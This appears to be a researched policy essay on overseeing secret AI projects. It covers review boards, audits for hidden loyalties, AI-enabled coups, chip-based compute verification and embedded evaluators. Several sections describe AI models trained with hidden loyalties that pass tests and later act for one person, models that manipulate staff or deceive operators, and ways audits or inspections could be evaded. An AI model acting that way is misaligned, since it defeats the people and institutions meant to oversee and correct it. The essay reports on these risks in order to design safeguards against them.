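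Their attitude changed only after a leak. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for a contractor, gave reporters a large collection of classified documents. That September *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly influencing commercial products. The *Times* wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness that Shumow and Ferguson had found. Within weeks NIST and RSA told people to stop using the generator.

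In December Reuters reported that RSA had received $10 million under a secret NSA contract to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE. RSA did not deny that the NSA had paid it, but "categorically" denied making a secret contract to use a generator it knew was flawed. It said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST's guidance after doubts arose in 2007.

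NIST then asked an advisory committee to review how it wrote such standards, and the committee recruited seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. Their reports, published in July 2014, criticised NIST's dependence on the NSA. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. NIST had already dropped the generator from a draft that April, and removed it from the final standard in 2015.

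Records released by NIST show that one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where Q came from. A colleague replied that Q was in essence a public key, the kind of number that normally has a matching secret one. The colleague added that the NSA had rejected generating Q openly, and that they were not allowed to discuss this in public. The reviewers could see such exchanges because NIST cooperated, but they had no power to search the NSA's files.

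Outside researchers have proved that the Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator could have a hidden key, but not that the NSA has one. In 2014 academic researchers put their own constants into several products and showed that an eavesdropper with the key could break some encrypted connections within seconds, but they could not do this with the original constants. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's research director, called the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 warning about a possible back door "regrettable", but did not admit that one existed. The circumstantial evidence is strong, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for refusing to generate the constant Q openly.

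NIST could have acted in 2007 without proof of bad intent by replacing the constants with ones generated by a public procedure. That would have removed the danger whether or not anyone held a key. The delay also mattered for other products. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, which would have let anyone with the matching key read supposedly private traffic.

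Outside researchers reached a similar limit at Sverdlovsk, where anthrax killed dozens of people in 1979. They established that the anthrax came from a military laboratory, but not what the laboratory had been making or why. In the early 1990s, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and animals had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the germs, which contaminated meat would not explain.

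### What leaks cost and what they exposed

A leaker does not need anyone's permission, so leaks can expose failures that every official body has missed or accepted. But the leaker may not understand how much damage the material can do. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee estimated that Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, most of which concerned military and intelligence programmes of interest to foreign adversaries, not Americans' privacy. The committee had overseen those programmes and had reasons to stress the harm, and the public cannot check its classified evidence.

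The harm is easier to see when someone releases a working tool. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the NSA. How the group got them is still not publicly known. In May 2017 attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files on computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

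Snowden's first disclosure showed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, though not their contents. A government privacy board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

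The official route would probably not have produced that result. Snowden claimed that it offered no protection to someone in his position, and DeVine confirms that contractors' staff gained specific protection from reprisals only in 2018. In any case, a complaint under the 1998 act would have gone to the intelligence committees, which already knew about the programme. Senator Wyden, a member of one of them, had objected for years but could only warn the public, without giving details, that the government's interpretation of the law would anger them. The 1998 route is mainly useful for raising problems that Congress does not know about, rather than ones its committees know about and have accepted.

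The law makes little distinction between revealing that a programme exists and publishing the details of a weapon. Someone who gives classified information to a newspaper loses whistleblower protection in either case, and American courts have not allowed leakers charged under the Espionage Act to argue that the disclosure served the public. Judges can consider the actual damage at sentencing, but the leaker has already taken the risk by then. Prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

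## Proposed oversight of secret AI projects

Since 2025, several researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed checks that a government or company could build into a powerful AI project from the start. These checks would not depend on leaks, which cannot be relied on and usually expose a programme after it has gone wrong. Most of the proposals borrow from existing inspectorates, review boards and reporting rules, and some would fix known faults in those systems. No government has publicly adopted any of the proposals for classified work.

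### A board that has to say yes

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and runs it as a single project. The paper considers what would make such a project less dangerous, and takes no position on whether it is wise or likely.

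The main safeguard is a board of civilian technical experts. The president would appoint them and the Senate would confirm them, as with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board can only make recommendations, but Congress would give the AGI board the power to refuse. The project would need its approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before the main training run;
- after that run, before engineers refine the model;
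- before the project's own staff start using the model;
- whenever the model is to get access to more data, computers or outside systems.

At each checkpoint, the engineers would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree.

Requiring the board's approval matters because empty seats would then stop a project, and a president who wanted it to continue would have to fill them. When the nuclear board lost its quorum, work at the weapons sites carried on without it. The president might choose loyal supporters, but Congress could copy the rule that no more than three of the nuclear board's five members may come from one party.

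Between checkpoints, staff would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and whenever its "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 16-fold increase would therefore trigger four rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's. The listed abilities would be milder than those that require a halt, which would give the project some warning.

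Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run by contacting a single duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible warning would reach the board and a senior official a few hours later. Only the board could then allow training to resume. A saboteur could abuse this power, but a false alarm would delay the project by only hours.

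The design has two large gaps. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so a strict board would probably impose long pauses. The board would also assess only technical safety, and the paper does not address what happens if a safe model obeys someone who wants to seize power.

### Hidden loyalties and divided control

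In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue that anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader might now replace those people with AI systems that obey only the leader, or keep the best tools for hacking, strategy and weapons design for a small group. The head of an AI project could also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it passed its tests, was deployed in the armed forces and later acted for the person it was loyal to.

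One proposal is to audit models for hidden loyalties. Auditors cannot rely on asking a model questions, because a maker who gave it a hidden loyalty would also have trained it to behave well until the time came to act on it. They also need to examine the model's training data, its internal workings and the records of who changed it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests that an audit's success depends heavily on what the auditors can access. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A real audit would be harder, because these teams knew there was something to find and no spy had tried to hide the evidence.

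Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want to prevent any one person from controlling the strongest AI systems. They recommend setting rules on what a model may do for anyone, including its own developers, and giving several institutions access to these systems. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Inside a secret project, one office might train the model, another might approve changes to its instructions, and a third might keep a log of all requests for congressional staff to read. An official who wanted the model's help planning the arrest of judges would then need accomplices in several offices.

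The September 2026 ruling against Anthropic complicates this, because it lets the Department of Defense (DoD) exclude a supplier for training a model to refuse certain orders. DoD could avoid the conflict by specifying the refusals itself, but then officials would be writing the restrictions meant to restrain them.

### Deeks's remedies and Patel's objections

Ashley Deeks, who described the "double black box" of secret AI, proposes oversight mainly through Congress. According to Patel, Deeks wants a framework statute that sets basic rules for high-risk AI in national security. It would ban AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons and require reports to Congress like those for covert operations. The government would also have to notify Congress of certain decisions involving AI, much as the War Powers Resolution requires for military action. A new joint committee of the House and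 Senate would specialise in the subject. Senator Gillibrand's 2026 bill includes versions of the nuclear ban and the notice requirement, but the notices would go to the existing Armed Services committees.

Patel supports reporting to Congress but doubts that it would be enough. It is unclear whether legislators should see all of an AI system's outputs, a list, or a few worked examples. They and their staff may be unable to judge what they receive. Many members of both parties also see AI as the key to competing with China, so they may not want to ask awkward questions.

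Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about why and how the military uses AI. Patel expects agencies to publish boilerplate unless Congress demands specifics, and notes that Congress has made the government consider declassifying important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. The published versions, though censored, showed how some programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the law. Congress could similarly require unclassified summaries of the lists of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum directed agencies to compile.

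The other main proposal is an expert board with access to classified information, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found little benefit in the bulk collection of phone records. Patel thinks such oversight is critical but that the board would need a much wider remit and far more money. Its members would also need protection from removal. In January 2025 President Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

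Patel would also strengthen the role of officials inside the agencies. Their chief AI officers must both promote AI and check that it is safe, a conflict similar to that of the DoD official who brings in new AI while overseeing some secret programmes. Splitting the job would remove the conflict, though Patel warns that a separate safety office could end up with no influence.

### What a chip could prove

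All these overseers depend heavily on what the project's staff tell them, but hardware could let them check some claims themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI chips could produce trustworthy records of how much computing a training run used, how the chips were connected and where they were. Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few companies and made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a small part of the chip industry.

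Suppose a project has promised to stop training a model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a former US executive order required developers to report. An inspector wants to confirm this without seeing the model. The following procedure is a simplified version of one Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

1. During training, a protected part of each chip counts its operations with a counter that cannot run backwards. From time to time it also records a fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
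2. The project keeps its training program, its data and saved copies of the model from many points in the run.
3. Afterwards, the inspector collects the fingerprints from a sample of chips and checks that they match the saved copies.
4. The inspector picks some stretches of the run at random. A sealed computer that both sides trust repeats them, starting from one saved copy and checking that the result matches the next.
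5. The sealed computer reports only whether the stretches matched and how many operations they took. The weights and data never leave the site.

This is similar to managed access at a chemical plant. The random checks work well against large-scale cheating. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the project has falsified 50, an inspector who repeats 60 has about a 4 per cent chance of missing all the false ones. If the project has falsified just one, the inspector has a 94 per cent chance of missing it.

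The procedure also doesn't cover chips the inspector does not know about, so someone would have to track chips from the factory onwards. A government that owns the building could open the chips and tamper with them, and O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against state-level attackers an unsolved problem. A foreign inspector might distrust the chips themselves, because most designs are American and the story of the NSA and the random-number generator gives other countries reason to worry about hidden weaknesses in American security products. Different types of chip can also round numbers slightly differently, so an honest rerun may not match exactly.

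The most serious limitation is that computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A project could stay within the computing limit it promised and still produce a model that can hack into a power station.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe chips that would work only with a current licence, so whoever issues the licences could stop a project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing verification tools outside the secret project, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories. The tools are less sensitive than the models, so the staff would need less strict clearances and could work with other countries.

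### How far the state could extend the secrecy

The US government might want to classify private AI research too, as it does with nuclear weapons data. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support such a scheme to keep dangerous methods from spreading, but expect it to conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

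The government has met that standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher doubt that a judge would do the same for AI research, because the government could point to the destruction nuclear weapons had caused but had no comparable evidence about AI. The government would have a much stronger case for suppressing the encryption weaknesses of 2026 than a paper on a better way to train models, because a working attack on common encryption could do harm within hours.

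The First Amendment partly protects computer code too. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and the courts treated the human-readable version as speech. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which only a machine can use. If so, the government could block the release of a model more easily than the publication of a paper about it.

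If courts treated models as speech, a compulsory licence for releasing them would need clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. A classified threshold, like the one under Executive Order 14409, would be hard to reconcile with clear standards if the review became compulsory.

These limits protect outsiders much better than insiders. People who sign a nondisclosure agreement to work on a secret project give up much of their freedom to write about it. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, in 1980. The First Amendment may keep the state from making all AI research secret, but it does not give anyone outside a classified project a way to learn what is happening inside it.

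### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier AI company give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he made these evaluators one of five principles for a new law. They could come from the government or from private organisations it licensed, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*.

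Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests shortly before release could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how well a company monitors its own use of a model, which nobody can judge from the model alone.

Anthropic has begun to try this out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Its six members have company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk staff, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.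 Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

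Evaluators like these would reach only part of any classified work. "Each frontier AI company" includes the eight that supply DoD's secret networks, so evaluators could study a model before its maker delivered it. But a company cannot share its customer's secrets. The evaluators would need clearances and a need-to-know, which only the government can arrange, and Anthropic's agreement with METR already excludes customer data. They would also not be stationed in a government computing centre where DoD trained its own model, unless a new law required it. If Congress adopts Amodei's idea, the law should state whether it covers such centres, because officials will otherwise probably assume that it does not.

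Evaluators would also have less power than the bank examiners whom Amodei cites as a precedent. In *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, banking law expert Julie Andersen Hill explains that examiners can order a bank to give up a line of business or replace its managers, and can close it in extreme cases, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. His November plan would let the government block unsafe models after independent testing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), but the evaluators could not block them.

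### A secret model with an ability nobody ordered

Suppose DoD hires Tern Systems, the fictional AI supplier, to train a model on classified data in a government computing centre under a waived special access programme (SAP). The model is meant to find weak points in military networks so that DoD can repair them. Halfway through training, a junior engineer runs a routine test and discovers an unplanned ability: the model can break into the control systems of civilian power grids without any help. DoD's cyber commanders are alarmed but also interested, since the same ability would work on an enemy's grid.

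The table shows how each design would deal with the discovery if the government had adopted it on its own.

| Design | What sets it in motion | What it may see | Can it stop the work? | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | The engineer's alarm, a report or a checkpoint | Everything that on-site contractors see | Yes, at once | The board, the project's auditors and risk staff, and the White House |
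| Forethought's audits and divided control | An audit, or a request that breaks the rules | Weights, training data and logs | It can block misuse, but not training | The institutions that share control |
| Deeks's statute and expert board | A use or decision that the law lists | Official reports, and secret files for the board | Only through a legal ban or Congress's control of money | Congress, and the public in summary |
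| Verification by chip | Nothing special, as the chips record all the time | The amount and type of computing | Only if the chips need a licence | The inspector, and perhaps other countries |
| Amodei's evaluators | Nothing special, if they are on site | Tern's own systems, but not the government's centre | No | Tern, and the public after redactions |

Only the board could stop the training that night, and even that would depend a good deal on the engineer. If attacks on power grids were not on the list of abilities to report, the engineer would have to recognise the danger and be willing to annoy the customer. Otherwise the discovery might go unreported until the next quarterly report or checkpoint.

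Deeks's statute might not apply at first, because an ability discovered in training is not yet a use of AI. If DoD later wanted to use the model against a foreign power grid, it would have to notify Congress, provided the law listed such operations. Congress could cover the earlier stage by requiring notice when a secret model crosses a danger threshold, whether or not anyone plans to use it. The board's findings could also go to the leaders of the defence committees, since people outside the executive branch might otherwise not hear about the halt.

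The chips would not have detected anything unusual, but if the board ordered a halt, their counters could show whether someone had secretly continued training the model on those machines. The divided control Forethought proposes would matter most if the board allowed the project to continue, because it would prevent any single commander from using the new ability in secret.

### Delay, leaks, capture and rivals

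The harm from review delays depends largely on what happens when reviewers are late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require government tests before a model's release but let the developer go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, so an understaffed agency would not block the release. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's board, an understaffed reviewer would halt the whole project.

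Neither rule suits every decision. A small experiment that engineers can undo could go ahead once a deadline has passed, while connecting a model to an outside network should wait for a vote. Mark and Scher add that American agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. That is a reason to settle in advance which body decides and how quickly, and to let it adjust the limits as the technology changes.

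Overseers can also leak secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, and one proposed remedy was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. That might prevent some leaks, but it would also discourage employees from speaking frankly. Outside attackers are also a threat. In March 2026 thieves stole a key that gave them access to public AI models at METR's expense, and in May attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes it lost no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses.

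Most of the risk of leaks through overseers is manageable if the evidence stays on the project's own machines and the overseers take away only their conclusions. Secret projects also already give many people access. Timber Wind had about 1,500 names on its access list, so adding 20 overseers would have lengthened it by little more than 1 per cent.

Capture, in which overseers start to serve the people they oversee, is harder to prevent. Hill told reporters that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what the evaluators see and can ignore their findings, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. Bank examiners have more power, yet after several failures critics complained that they were too close to the banks. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund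 evaluators, so that they would not depend on the companies for work.

The agency running a secret project would control its overseers' clearances, and outsiders could not read their reports to check whether the overseers had become too lenient. Congress could reduce this danger by giving overseers fixed terms and their own budget, and by publishing how many warnings they issued and how many the project rejected. These numbers would not reveal how the model works. Good candidates for overseer would still be scarce, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

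The last worry is that rivals will not accept similar checks. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to make this a weak objection to reasonable caution. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider the race the greater danger. They think a national AI project would carry a high risk of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule, although it would make misuse by terrorists less likely. They would prefer countries to work together to build the means to halt frontier AI, and eventually to use them.

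Many of the proposed checks would help a country against its rivals, because they could catch a stolen model, a model that deceives its operators, or an official planning a coup. But a pause of several months could make the country lose a real lead, and if the project is secret, the pause probably will not slow its rivals. If the country wanted them to pause too, it would have to reveal that the project existed and offer some proof that work had stopped.
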